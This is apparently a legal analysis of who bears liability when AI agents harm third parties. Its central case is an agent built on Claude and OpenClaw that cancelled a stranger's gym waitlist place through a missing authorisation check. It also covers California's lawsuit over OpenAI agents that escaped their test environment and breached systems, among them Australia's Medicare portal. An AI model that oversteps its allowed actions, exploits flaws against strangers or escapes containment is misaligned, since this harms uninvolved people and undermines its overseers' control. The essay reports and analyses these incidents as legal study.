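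OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the break-in the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. But Bonta has accused OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

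The first part of OpenAI's answer has the same weakness as Steinberger's remark about other agent software, and in it OpenAI comes close to conceding that the problem was foreseeable. The second part is more useful to OpenAI because a court orders a company to change its practices when the danger is likely to continue, and OpenAI could argue that its new safeguards leave nothing to correct. Bonta has prepared for this argument by describing later incidents and citing OpenAI's own finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

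The nuisance claim is ambitious but has some precedent. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order that three companies pay to remove lead paint hazards from older homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Lead paint stays dangerous until someone removes it, but it is harder to identify a lasting hazard from a two-day computer intrusion, unless the way OpenAI tests its models counts as one.

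California Attorney General Bonta does not have to find a victim with a recoverable loss, a requirement that would defeat the removed gym member's claim. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. If he wins, the court could make those experiments safer for everyone, including people who never learn that an agent has harmed them.

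Those people would not receive much money from a victory. The Unfair Competition Law does not provide for damages, and a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if they have suffered a special injury. Someone harmed by an OpenAI agent might still be able to use the court's findings against OpenAI in a later negligence claim, but the findings would not bind Anthropic or a court in Melbourne.

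The facts also favour Bonta more than they would a claimant in the gym case. OpenAI trained the models, ran the agents and built the environment they escaped from, so it was in effect both the developer and the user. Anthropic had no such control over Bird's agent. The law readily imposes a duty on someone with as much control as OpenAI had. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders slipped away from their supervisors on an island and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the supervisors could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because they had been in charge of the offenders and could foresee what they might do to get away.

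A private lawsuit against OpenAI may be a closer guide to liability for harm to strangers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit brought by a claimant using the name Doe over another person's use of the chatbot. Doe's claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn, and Doe is seeking punitive damages. A ruling on the negligence claim would have to address what a developer owes to people who never used its product, although the case involves conversations, not commands.

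### The Medicare breach

Bonta's complaint mentions attacks on "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information". One of these was probably the June 2026 attack in which an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government began planning tighter controls on AI.

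The three-month delay may be the most important fact for liability. People cannot limit harm or sue over it if they do not know it happened, and the removed gym member probably does not know. Requiring developers to report such incidents promptly would help, but victims would still need a right to compensation. Patients whose records an agent had only opened would have trouble proving the loss needed for a negligence claim, and the new privacy tort would require them to show OpenAI had been at least reckless.

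The breach also affects what Australian courts will regard as foreseeable. After September, no large developer could tell an Australian judge that nobody had thought an agent might get into a stranger's records.

### The developers' defences

Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers would both blame Bird, who chose the parts, connected his gym account and could have required approval for each step. This defence is strongest where the user knows more than the developer, for example about which accounts the agent can reach, but it is weak on the central issue of how Claude behaves when it finds an unprotected command. In *Donoghue*, it mattered that nobody could inspect the ginger beer between the factory and the customer, because it came in a dark, sealed bottle. Bird similarly could not see in advance what Claude would do. Even if he was careless, a developer that should have expected such carelessness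 could share the liability.

Misuse is a better defence, but it does not fit the facts, because booking a gym class is what people are supposed to do with an agent. If Bird had told the agent to cancel the places of everyone ahead of him, Anthropic could say that he had used the tool to harm other people, and a court would probably put most or all of the blame on him. Anthropic might argue instead that connecting Claude to OpenClaw was the misuse. It would then have to explain why, when it cut off OpenClaw's users in April, its reason was the cost of their traffic and not the danger.

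Giving their code away would not exempt OpenClaw's developers from negligence, since someone who gives a neighbour a ladder with a rung they know to be cracked can be liable for the fall. A licence that disclaims liability is an arrangement with users, not with third parties. But free release does affect what a court can reasonably expect of the developers. Volunteers cannot pay for the testing that Anthropic can, or control what people do with modified copies, but they can make the default settings of the version they publish safer at little expense.

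Both developers would also blame the booking service, whose missing check made the cancellation possible. Niusha Shafiabady, the IT professor who criticised OpenClaw's lack of guardrails, partly agrees with them. She told ACS that AI had not created the flaw, only found it faster than a human would. But the flaw was a well-known one. According to TechRepublic, OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, ranked this kind of missing check as the number one risk for APIs in 2023. Developers who release an agent onto the internet should expect it to come across such flaws, and should decide in advance what it will do.

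## What the gym and its booking service owed the member

Graham Barlow of TechRadar blamed the gym's system for being so easy to break. Another company wrote that system and probably had no contract with the removed member. The member's best claim against the gym is therefore under consumer law, while a claim against the booking service would mostly depend on negligence. Privacy law may also have required both businesses to protect the member's data.

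### The missing check

According to the agent's message to Bird, which The Next Web quotes, the system treated three commands differently when one member tried to use them on behalf of another:

| Command | What it does | Response when used for another member |
|---|---|---|
| createReservation | Books a class | Refuses with a 403 error |
| joinWaitlist | Adds a member to a waitlist | Refuses with a 403 error |
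| cancelReservation | Cancels a booking or waitlist place | Cancels it |

Security specialists call this flaw broken object level authorisation. The "object" is a single record, such as one member's place on a waitlist. SC Media's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?* gives the example of a carmaker whose app would unlock any car if the user entered its identification number, which anyone could read through the windscreen. *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, a Japanese translation of OWASP's guidance, has an example closer to the gym case, in which an online storage service deletes any document whose identifier it receives, so users can delete one another's files.

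This flaw still tops OWASP's list for APIs, and its wider category, broken access control, is first in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). On average, 3.73 per cent of the applications tested had at least one of the category's 40 weaknesses. That figure may be too low, because OWASP's data mostly cover flaws that automated tools can find, and such tools cannot easily determine which member owns a booking. Missing authorisation rose from ninth place to fourth in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a ranking by the American non-profit MITRE.

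The booking service also had an official warning. In July 2023, the Australian and American security agencies ACSC, CISA and NSA advised developers in *Preventing web application access control abuse* to check authorisation on every request that modifies or deletes data. They listed past leaks caused by this kind of flaw, including one that exposed more than 800 million financial files and the AT&T leak for which Andrew Auernheimer was prosecuted.

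To fix the flaw, the booking service would have to make its system check who owns a booking before cancelling it, and refuse if the booking belongs to someone else. The rule needs exceptions, since gym staff must be able to cancel anyone's place. This is partly why ACSC, CISA and NSA say that no standard code can solve the problem for every application. Long, random identifiers make other people's records harder to guess, but they do not replace the check, and the agent obtained the removed member's identifier despite its length.

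### The gym's guarantee to its members

Section 60 of the Australian Consumer Law guarantees that a business will supply services to consumers with due care and skill. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Services not done with due care and skill* explains that suppliers must use an acceptable level of skill and take "all necessary care to avoid loss or damage". The guarantee applies automatically, and a gym cannot remove it through its membership terms. An exception for recreational services allows gyms to limit their liability for death and injury, but it does not cover a lost booking.

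This claim avoids the main weakness of the member's negligence claims. The member does not have to establish a duty of care for purely financial loss, because the statute creates the obligation. The member also does not have to prove anything about what Bird knew.

The gym would answer that it took care. It bought software from a major provider, could not read the code and had no reason to suspect a flaw. If the guarantee covers only the gym's own conduct, that is a good defence.

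The member can reply that the gym promised a service and chose another company to run part of it. In *Wong Mee Wan v Kwan Kin Travel Services* (1995), a tourist drowned after a speedboat crash on a package tour. The Privy Council held the tour company liable for the boat operator's carelessness because the company had undertaken to provide the whole tour with reasonable care, including the parts it gave to others. Similarly, a gym that requires members to book through an app has arguably made booking part of its service.

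The wording of the Australian Consumer Law gives the member the stronger argument, provided that somebody involved in running the service was careless. Section 61 separately guarantees that services will be fit for a purpose the consumer has made known. Under section 267, a supplier has a defence to a section 61 claim if the failure was caused only by somebody who was not its agent or employee. The gym could try to blame the booking service or Bird under that rule. But section 267 expressly excludes claims about due care and skill from the defence, which suggests that a supplier cannot avoid those claims merely by blaming a contractor.

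The remedy depends on whether the failure was major. A failure is major if, for example, a reasonable consumer who knew about it would not have bought the service. Few people would refuse a gym membership because of one lost waitlist place, so this failure was probably not major. In that case, according to the Legal Services Commission of South Australia, the consumer must first give the supplier a chance to fix it. The gym could have done so before the class by restoring the member to first place.

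After the class, the gym could no longer restore the member's place. Section 267 lets a consumer end the contract or claim a reduction in price if a failure cannot be remedied, so the member might argue for the right to cancel the membership. A court would probably be reluctant to allow that for one class in a year's membership, and might treat a free class as an adequate remedy.

The member can also claim compensation for any reasonably foreseeable loss the failure caused, as Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024) explains. As in negligence, the amount would depend on whether someone dropped out of the class.

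Damages can also cover disappointment. In *Moore v Scenic Tours* (2020), the High Court let a passenger recover for distress and disappointment after floods turned much of a luxury river cruise into a bus trip. People also go to fitness classes partly for pleasure, but a court would award very little for a missed class, and nothing if the member never noticed missing it.

### The booking service's duty of care

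Australian Contract Law's *Consumer guarantees overview* notes that consumer guarantees operate independently of contract, so the member would not need a contract with the booking service to rely on one. If members used the booking service's own app, they could argue that the service supplied them directly, even though the gym paid. The booking service would reply that its only customer was the gym. The answer would depend on whose name was on the app and whose terms members accepted.

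If that argument failed, the member would have to sue the booking service in negligence. Carelessness would be fairly easy to prove, because the company had made the check for two commands and so plainly knew how to make it for the third. If the flaw led to 500 wrongful cancellations a year across all the company's gyms, at an average loss of A$18, members would lose A$9,000 a year because of a fault that an engineer could probably correct in a day or two.

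The loss is still purely economic, so the member would need to show that the booking service owed a duty to prevent it. The case for a duty is stronger than against Bird. The booking service knew that members relied on its records, and it alone decided which commands its system accepted. Members could not inspect the code, and most had probably never heard of the company. They were also an identifiable group, which reduces the concern about unlimited liability.

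However, the member's claim against the gym makes it less likely that the booking service owed the member a duty. In *Brookfield Multiplex v Owners Corporation* (2014), the High Court held that a builder owed no duty to the later owners of serviced apartments over the cost of hidden defects. The court thought it important that the buyers' contracts protected them. Gym members do not negotiate detailed contracts, but the consumer guarantee still protects them. A court could conclude that the member should claim from the gym, and the gym from the booking service.

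That reasoning is much less persuasive if a heart clinic uses the same booking software and the flaw leads to a patient's injury. The company would then have to rely on another defence, that someone else caused the harm.

### Whether the booking service can blame a stranger

The leading Australian case on this defence is *Modbury Triangle Shopping Centre v Anzil* (2000). Tony Anzil worked in a video shop in a South Australian shopping centre. The centre's owner had set the car park lights to go off at 10 pm. Anzil left work about half an hour later, and three men attacked him in the dark, one of them with a baseball bat. He argued that the owner should have left the lights on.

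The High Court rejected his claim by four votes to one. A property owner generally has no duty to protect visitors from criminal attacks by strangers, even foreseeable ones. The law does not usually make people liable for failing to prevent harm, and the shopping centre had no control over the attackers. The judges accepted that some relationships create a duty to protect, such as employer and employee or school and pupil.

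The booking service could likewise say that Bird's agent chose the victim and sent the command, and that the service merely failed to stop it. If a court accepted this description, *Modbury* would be a serious obstacle, even for the heart patient.

But the booking service's own system deleted the waitlist entry, whereas the shopping centre did not carry out the attack with the bat. A cloakroom attendant who gives your coat to someone without asking for a ticket has done more than fail to stop a thief. The booking system likewise carried out a cancellation without checking whose place it was.

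The company could object that this distinction would treat every hacked business as having done the harm itself, because a computer carries out every command an intruder sends it. This is a fair objection, so it is safer to rely on control, which was also important in *Modbury*. A booking company can decide which commands its system accepts, whereas a landlord has no such control over what strangers do in a car park at night. The argument would be weaker if an intruder had defeated a properly designed check, because the company would then have used its control with reasonable care.

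*Modbury* also concerned deliberate crime, which the judges regarded as unpredictable. The gym cancellation was probably not a crime, because there was no guilty mind, and was an ordinary consequence of leaving out the check. Bill Simpson-Young, head of the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety organisation, told the ABC that the internet runs on "software that has holes" and that capable agents break this model. If he is right, booking companies have ever less reason to assume that nobody will find their mistakes.

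The member would also find it easier to prove that better security would have prevented the harm. In *Adeels Palace v Moubarak* (2009), a gunman shot two people at a Sydney restaurant. The High Court held that the restaurant owed its customers a duty, but the two victims lost because they could not prove that more security staff would have stopped him. An authorisation check would almost certainly have stopped Bird's agent. The system had refused its attempts to book for other members, and no account reports that it found a way around those refusals.

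Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to stolen data in *Dittman v UPMC* (2018). Criminals had taken the personal details of about 62,000 employees from a medical company and used them to file false tax returns. The court allowed the employees' negligence claim to proceed. It reasoned that the employer had created the risk by collecting the data and storing them without adequate security, so the thieves' crimes did not remove its duty. It also held that the claim was not barred because the loss was financial. *Dittman* is a better comparison for the gym case than the case about a dark car park, although it does not bind Australian courts and the employees had been required to provide their details.

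*Modbury* therefore probably does not protect the booking service, which would help the heart patient more than the removed gym member.

### Data security under the Privacy Act

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 requires the organisations it covers to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from misuse, interference and loss, and from unauthorised access, modification or disclosure. A waitlist entry linked to a member is personal information, and cancelling it was an unauthorised modification. The duty does not depend on how much the entry was worth.

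Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act. Many independent gyms would be small enough, but the exemption does not apply to a business that provides a health service and holds health information. A health service includes an activity intended to maintain or improve someone's health, and the Information Commissioner's guidance gives gyms as an example of a provider. Many gyms ask new members about heart conditions, injuries or medication, and a gym that keeps the answers is probably covered by the Act whatever its turnover. A small dance studio that holds only names and payment details is more likely to be exempt.

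The booking service is probably too large for the exemption if Bird was right to call it a major provider. Both businesses could owe the duty for the same entry, because the Act covers information an organisation controls as well as information on its own computers.

The gym and the booking service would have different reasonable steps to take. The booking service wrote the cancellation command and could test it. ACSC, CISA and NSA advise organisations that rent software to choose reputable suppliers and install security updates promptly. The agencies say these organisations may also consider security testing if they have the resources, but warn that testing may disrupt the supplier's service and that organisations should take legal advice first. A court could reasonably expect a gym to choose its supplier carefully, but could hardly expect it to look for flaws by attacking the supplier's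 system.

The Federal Court imposed the first civil penalty under the Privacy Act in October 2025. Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, had bought a smaller business with weak computer security. Criminals broke in about two months later, in February 2022, and stole the personal information of more than 223,000 people. The company agreed to penalties of A$5.8 million, of which A$4.2 million was for failing to take reasonable steps to protect the information and the rest was for its slow and inadequate response. The theft did not excuse the company, and the judge counted its overreliance on outside providers against it.

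That last point is a warning to gyms that leave everything to a supplier, but the gym case is much smaller. Australian Clinical Labs held health records and credit card details, whereas the only reported harm at the gym was to one person's place in a queue. The Commissioner would have more reason to investigate the booking service if the same command had worked at hundreds of gyms.

A penalty goes to the government. The member has no general right to sue for a breach of the Act's security rule, but can complain to the gym or booking service and then to the Information Commissioner, who can order compensation. In a 2021 decision about leaked details of asylum seekers, the Commissioner set a range of A$500 to A$4,000 for general anxiety or embarrassment. A waitlist entry is much less sensitive, and the Commissioner can decline to pursue trivial complaints. A complaint is still more realistic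 than a lawsuit, because it is free and avoids the argument about a duty of care.

The Act probably did not require either business to tell the member what had happened, because its notification scheme covers only unauthorised access, disclosure or loss that is likely to cause serious harm. But after receiving Bird's email, the booking service could have searched its records for bookings that were cancelled from another member's account. The search might have identified the removed member and anyone else affected. If the service left the flaw unfixed after the email, later victims would have a stronger claim, because it could no longer say it did not know about the flaw.

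### The American approach

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats poor data security as a possible breach of its general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A company can also deceive customers by promising better security than it provides.

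Wyndham, a hotel group, challenged this approach after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the hackers had obtained payment details from more than 619,000 people, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself a victim of crime. It also argued that the FTC's theory would let the agency sue supermarkets for failing to sweep up banana peels properly. In *FTC v Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers had slipped on banana peels would hardly deserve immunity.

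The FTC has no exemption for businesses with a low turnover, so even a small gym could fall within its powers. One lost waitlist place would not be a substantial injury, but a small harm to many people can be. The FTC would therefore consider how many customers were exposed to the flaw. As with the Australian security rule, the member could not sue under the FTC's statute.

### The unlocked door

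People who blame the booking system often compare it to an unlocked house. The comparison does not excuse the intruder, because an unlocked door is no defence to theft.

The owner of the house may still be liable to other people whose property was inside. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief took jewellery while he was away. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because he had a duty to take reasonable care of the house, and theft was exactly what locking the door would have prevented.

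The same court reached a different result in *P Perl (Exporters) v Camden London Borough Council* (1984). The council had failed to secure an empty flat, and thieves used it to break through a wall into the shop next door. The council owed the shop no duty to keep them out, because it had no special relationship with the shop and no control over the thieves.

The gym is closer to the decorator because it had taken the member on as a customer and accepted responsibility for their bookings. The booking service is harder to place. It had no contract with the member, but it had taken charge of the member's booking, whereas the council had never looked after anything belonging to the shop. The service resembles a locksmith hired by the decorator to secure the house who fitted locks to only two of its three doors.

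In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), an English judge used the burglary comparison to reject a customer's claim against the company behind Currys and PC World. Hackers had stolen customer data from the company, and the customer sued it for misuse of private information. The judge reasoned that someone who carelessly leaves a window open has not misused the documents a burglar steals. He also rejected a negligence claim, partly because data protection legislation already imposed a duty on the company.

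That second reason works less well in Australia, where the Privacy Act lets victims complain to the Commissioner but generally gives them no right to sue over poor security. It would be odd to deny a heart patient a negligence claim because of a statute that does not let the patient sue. The open window comparison also fits stolen data better than a cancelled appointment, because the burglar takes the documents himself, while the booking company's own system cancels the appointment.

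## How the loss is shared among several parties

Every possible defendant in the gym case can blame somebody else, but that is not in itself a defence, because one loss can have several legal causes. The number of parties at fault affects how much each of them pays, and whether the victim is fully compensated if one has no money.

### Several causes of one loss

According to Carter Newell's *The ‘but for’ test of causation in Australian law*, a claimant in negligence must prove causation by showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that it is appropriate for the defendant's liability to extend to that harm.

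The cancellation had at least three necessary conditions. Without Bird's request for a class, the agent would not have been in the booking system. If Claude had output a question instead of a command, or OpenClaw had blocked the command, the member would have stayed in first place. And if the booking system had checked whose place it was, it would have refused the cancellation.

Each of these was a cause of the whole loss, not of a third of it. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and a spark, and it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the fire the spark caused. When a court gives each defendant a percentage, it measures responsibility. In *Podrebersek v Australian Iron & Steel* (1985), the High Court compared how far each party had fallen short of reasonable care and how important its conduct had been in causing the harm.

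The careless part of what someone did must have been necessary for the harm to happen, and asking for a gym class is not careless. Sometimes a missing precaution makes no difference. If a user always taps "yes" without reading, an approval step would not have stopped the cancellation, so the developers' failure to provide one did not cause it.

### Whether the agent's act breaks the chain

Bird's lawyer would argue that the agent did something nobody asked for, and that this act, rather than Bird's request, caused the loss. This argument relies on the rule, described by the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, that an independent act between the carelessness and the harm can break the chain of causation and free the first wrongdoer from liability.

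Lawyers often say that a later act must be "free, deliberate and informed" to break the chain of causation, a phrase discussed in Hearsay's *The shifting of onus fallacy*. Even a free decision may not break the chain. In *Medlin v State Government Insurance Commission* (1995), a philosophy professor retired early because of pain from a car accident. The High Court held that his decision to retire did not break the chain, since the injury had led him to make it.

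A judge in Victoria gave a more useful test for software in *Haber v Walker* (1963). To break the chain of causation, the later event must ordinarily be either a voluntary human act or an independent event so unlikely that people would call it a coincidence. The agent's cancellation was neither, since Claude is not human and the agent was in the booking system because Bird had sent it there. Its surprising behaviour may still help Bird show that he could not have foreseen the risk and so was not careless.

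The argument is even weaker for the other parties. Anthropic can hardly call the agent's behaviour an intervening cause when that behaviour is what the claimant is complaining about. The booking service can hardly rely on the agent's command either, because an authorisation check exists to stop commands like this one. McCague Borlack, a Canadian law firm, notes that the defence is unavailable where the later conduct "was the very thing that should have been anticipated".

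If the agent had asked first and Bird had replied "do it", his answer would have been free, deliberate and informed. That might well break the chain of causation for Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers. It would protect the booking service less, because the check should also stop people who misuse the system on purpose.

### Joint and proportionate liability

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer. That wrongdoer can then ask the others to contribute. If one is bankrupt or has disappeared, the remaining wrongdoers bear the missing share.

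The Australian Government Solicitor's *Proportionate liability* (2015) explains why Australia moved away from this rule. Liability insurance became much more expensive in 2001 and 2002, and governments responded by making each wrongdoer in certain claims pay only its own share. Victoria's version, introduced in 2003, is Part IVAA of the Wrongs Act. It covers claims for economic loss or property damage arising from a failure to take reasonable care, but not claims for injury.

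The heart patient from the earlier examples could therefore still recover the full A$500,000 from any careless defendant that could pay. A person who lost only money would have to collect from each defendant separately.

Part IVAA applies to "persons" whose acts or omissions caused the loss. Software is not a person, so a court could not assign 30 per cent of the responsibility to Claude and leave the victim to bear that share of the loss.

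### A lost flight

Suppose an agent finds that a travel booking system lacks a check and cancels a stranger's A$2,000 flight, and the airline refunds nothing. Assume a court finds that the booking service, the agent's developers and the user were all careless, and that each owed the passenger a duty of care. Assuming a duty of care is generous to the passenger, because the loss is purely economic.

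The court gives the booking service 40 per cent of the responsibility (A$800), the developers 35 per cent (A$700) and the user 25 per cent (A$500). These shares are only illustrative, since no Australian court has divided a loss of this kind. The passenger would receive:

| Who cannot pay | Under joint and several liability | Under proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A$2,000 | A$2,000 |
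| The user | A$2,000 | A$1,500 |
| The developers | A$2,000 | A$1,300 |
| The booking service | A$2,000 | A$1,200 |

If the user is bankrupt, someone else must bear the user's A$500 share. Under joint and several liability, the booking service and the developers would probably split the whole loss in the ratio 40 to 35, so the booking service would pay about A$1,067 and the developers about A$933. Under proportionate liability, they would pay A$800 and A$700, and the passenger would bear the remaining A$500.

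Under an unusual Victorian rule, the court must ignore the responsibility of anyone who is not a party to the case, unless that person has died or is a company that has been wound up (section 24AI, reproduced in *Part IVAA Proportionate Liability*, 2007). A passenger who sued only the booking service could therefore recover all A$2,000 from it, unless the service brought the others into the case. In New South Wales, the court may count the responsibility of wrongdoers who are not parties, so the service might pay only A$800 and the passenger would have to bring a new case against the others.

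The Victorian rule gives claimants a good reason to sue the richest defendant and leave it to find the other responsible parties. The booking service could join a user in Melbourne to the case fairly easily, but it would have more trouble joining a company in San Francisco or a volunteer programmer.

The courts have not settled whether a person who owed the victim no duty can still count as a wrongdoer. If the user owed the passenger no duty of care but the court still assigned the user 25 per cent of the loss, the passenger could not recover that A$500 from anyone. The Australian Government Solicitor reports that some judges have required a wrongdoer to have committed a legal wrong against the claimant, which would prevent this outcome, but that the legislation does not expressly require this.

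The Supreme Court of Victoria considered a related question in September 2026. According to Lander & Rogers' *Proportionate liability under part IVAA of the Wrongs Act 1958 (Vic)*, the owner of an aged care facility sued an architect, represented by the law firm, for carelessness. It also sued a builder for breaking contractual warranties that applied whether or not the builder was careless. The architect wanted to subtract the builder's share from its own liability. The court found "doubt and debate" in the earlier cases and left the issue for trial. If the architect's argument is right, the booking service might be able to subtract the airline's share from what it owes the passenger, even if the passenger is suing the airline only for breaking its promise to fly.

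### What the contracts say

The user, the developers and the booking service may have contracts that divide the cost differently. Either of two sets of Anthropic's terms could apply, depending on how Bird connected OpenClaw to Claude. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force in April 2026, covered personal subscriptions. The *Commercial Terms of Service* covered access through an API key, a code that lets a program use Claude and is billed by volume.

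Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for "all Actions", which include manipulating software and interacting with other systems on the user's behalf. They warn that these actions may not "operate as you intended". They also prohibit automated access without an API key unless Anthropic permits it, so a subscriber who used OpenClaw may have broken the contract just by connecting it.

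Anthropic's commercial terms make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a human should review Claude's output. Anthropic provides the service "as is" under both its commercial and consumer terms. The consumer terms limit what Anthropic owes a user to $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, and the commercial terms generally limit each side's liability to 12 months' fees. Google's general terms set a similar limit of $200 or 12 months' fees, according to Loyal Agents, a project that compares the terms of AI services.

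OpenClaw's contract is much shorter. OpenClaw says the program is licensed under the MIT licence, a standard free software licence. It provides the code without warranty and states that the authors are not liable for claims or damages. It does not require the user to cover the authors' costs. According to Claw Times, when a user demanded a refund after the agent made mistakes, Steinberger offered the full purchase price, which was zero.

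These terms do not bind the removed member, who never agreed to them. If Anthropic owed the member A$18 or the heart patient A$500,000, it could not rely on its $100 limit against either.

### How an indemnity moves the cost

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's liability. Under the consumer terms, users promise to indemnify Anthropic against claims related to their use of the service or to Claude's actions. Commercial customers give a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to their inputs or to certain breaches of the terms, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. In return, Anthropic promises to defend commercial customers against intellectual property claims, but this would not help a customer whose agent had cancelled a flight.

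Suppose Anthropic is responsible for the developers' whole A$700 share in the flight example. If the indemnity works, the user ends up paying A$1,200 instead of A$500. This doesn't affect the passenger unless the extra debt leaves the user unable to pay.

In Victoria, the indemnity might not work for the flight. Under section 24AJ, a defendant who has been given a proportionate share of liability cannot be required to indemnify another wrongdoer in the same case. Mallesons describes such provisions as a way to stop wrongdoers from undermining the scheme by passing their shares to one another. New South Wales allows parties to opt out of the scheme by agreement, but it is uncertain whether Victoria does.

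Section 24AJ would not apply to the heart patient's claim, because injury claims are outside Part IVAA. With the same shares, a private user would owe A$125,000 directly and might owe Anthropic another A$175,000 under the indemnity. An Australian court could refuse to enforce such a broad indemnity, because the Australian Consumer Law bans unfair terms in standard consumer contracts. Anthropic's choice of California law would probably not prevent this. In the *Valve* case on video games, the Federal Court applied Australian consumer guarantees even though the company had chosen the law of Washington State.

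Businesses can agree in advance how to share these risks. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services*, about agents that book holidays, advises travel platforms, AI suppliers and hotels to agree who pays for cancellations "made without proper approval". The law firm adds that a limit on liability caps the bill but does not establish who has to help a stranded traveller at midnight. A gym and its booking service could make a similar agreement, but the removed member could still claim from the gym under the consumer guarantees.

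### Finding the records

Dividing responsibility depends on proving who did what. Security Affairs reports a warning from Australia's signals directorate that accountability is harder to establish when decisions pass through chains of models, tools and services. In the gym case, the records are probably in four places:

- The WhatsApp thread on Bird's phone shows what he asked and when the agent replied.
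- OpenClaw's session files, normally on the user's own computer, should show the commands it carried out.
- Anthropic may have the text that went into and came out of Claude.
- The booking service's server logs should show which account cancelled the place, and at what time.

Together, the server logs and the WhatsApp thread could settle the disputed order of events. Anthropic's records would matter more in a dispute about whether Claude output a command that OpenClaw should have held back. Nobody has said publicly which of these records survive.

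A stranger could start by asking the booking service for the personal information it holds about them. The Privacy Act allows such requests if it covers the service, although the service may withhold details that would unreasonably affect somebody else's privacy. If the service would not identify the account behind the cancellation, the stranger could ask a Victorian court for preliminary discovery, an order to hand over information before a lawsuit begins. Courts make such orders to help people find out whom to sue, or whether they have a case.

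Once the lawsuit has started, each defendant must disclose relevant documents, and the court can order outsiders to produce theirs. An Australian order may be hard to enforce against Anthropic in San Francisco, but a US federal statute, section 1782, allows American courts to order people and companies to produce evidence for foreign proceedings. Anthropic's terms allow it to disclose a commercial customer's confidential information when a court requires it, though it must normally tell the customer first.

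The records may disappear before then. Bird can delete his own files, and the commercial terms let customers ask Anthropic to destroy their data, with exceptions for backups and legal requirements. A stranger should therefore start by writing to everyone involved to ask them to keep their records. In Victoria, it is a crime to destroy a document to keep it out of a reasonably likely legal proceeding, and such a letter would make it hard to claim that the deletion was innocent.

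All of this would cost far more than an A$2,000 flight, so a passenger would probably rely on whatever the booking service handed over voluntarily. A heart patient with an A$500,000 claim could justify the expense.

### Who should bear the loss

Lawyers and economists often begin this debate with *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to act, even if most people would blame someone else.

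The booking service could clearly have prevented the harm from the flaw at the gym at the lowest cost. Suppose an engineer could add the missing check in two days for A$2,000. The check would protect every member of every gym that used the system from both human intruders and agents from any developer.

The case for making developers pay depends on considering many flawed booking systems together. If 5,000 systems lack the same check, repairing them all costs A$10 million, and many of their owners do not know a repair is needed. If spending A$1 million on the agent would prevent most of the harm, developers can prevent it at lower cost. They can also learn from failures across all their users, while each booking company sees only its own system.

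That comparison leaves out the cost to users. If an approval step takes 50 cents' worth of their time in each of ten million tasks a year, it costs A$5 million annually, and by the end of the second year it would have been cheaper to repair the booking systems. If the agent asks only before cancellations, which occur in one task in 20, the annual cost falls to A$250,000. The answer therefore depends on how well the developers design the safeguard.

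The best argument for making users pay is that they alone know what the task is worth and which accounts the agent can reach. They also benefit from the agent's work, and can book an important appointment themselves. But in 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to identify the party best placed to compare the costs of accidents and precautions and act on the result. Bird might have been able to do that for a gym class, but most private users know too little about how models behave.

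Ernest Weinrib and other theorists critical of Calabresi's approach argue that tort law exists to make a wrongdoer repair a wrong to a particular person, regardless of who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. A practical objection is that if booking services always paid, developers would have little financial reason to stop their agents from exploiting flaws.

Sharing the loss gives each party some reason to take care, but perhaps not enough. Suppose a booking service could prevent a A$2,000 loss by spending A$1,000. If it expects the developers and the user to be careless too, proportionate liability would cost it only A$800, so it would save money by doing nothing. Joint and several liability gives a solvent company a stronger incentive, because it may have to pay the other parties' shares as well as its own.

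### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

In October 2020, the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless, and to carry insurance. Compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. If a system had several operators, they would have been jointly and severally liable to the victim, then divided the cost according to how much control each had over the risk. The European Commission instead proposed fault-based rules, which it later withdrew. A gym booking agent would probably not have counted as high-risk under Parliament's plan.

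*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, goes further by proposing that developers of advanced models be strictly liable for some harms and required to carry insurance. Weil would also allow punitive damages where an accident revealed a risk of harm too large to insure. He is mainly concerned with catastrophe, but an insurer that based premiums on a developer's test results would also have a reason to care about agents that cancel strangers' bookings.

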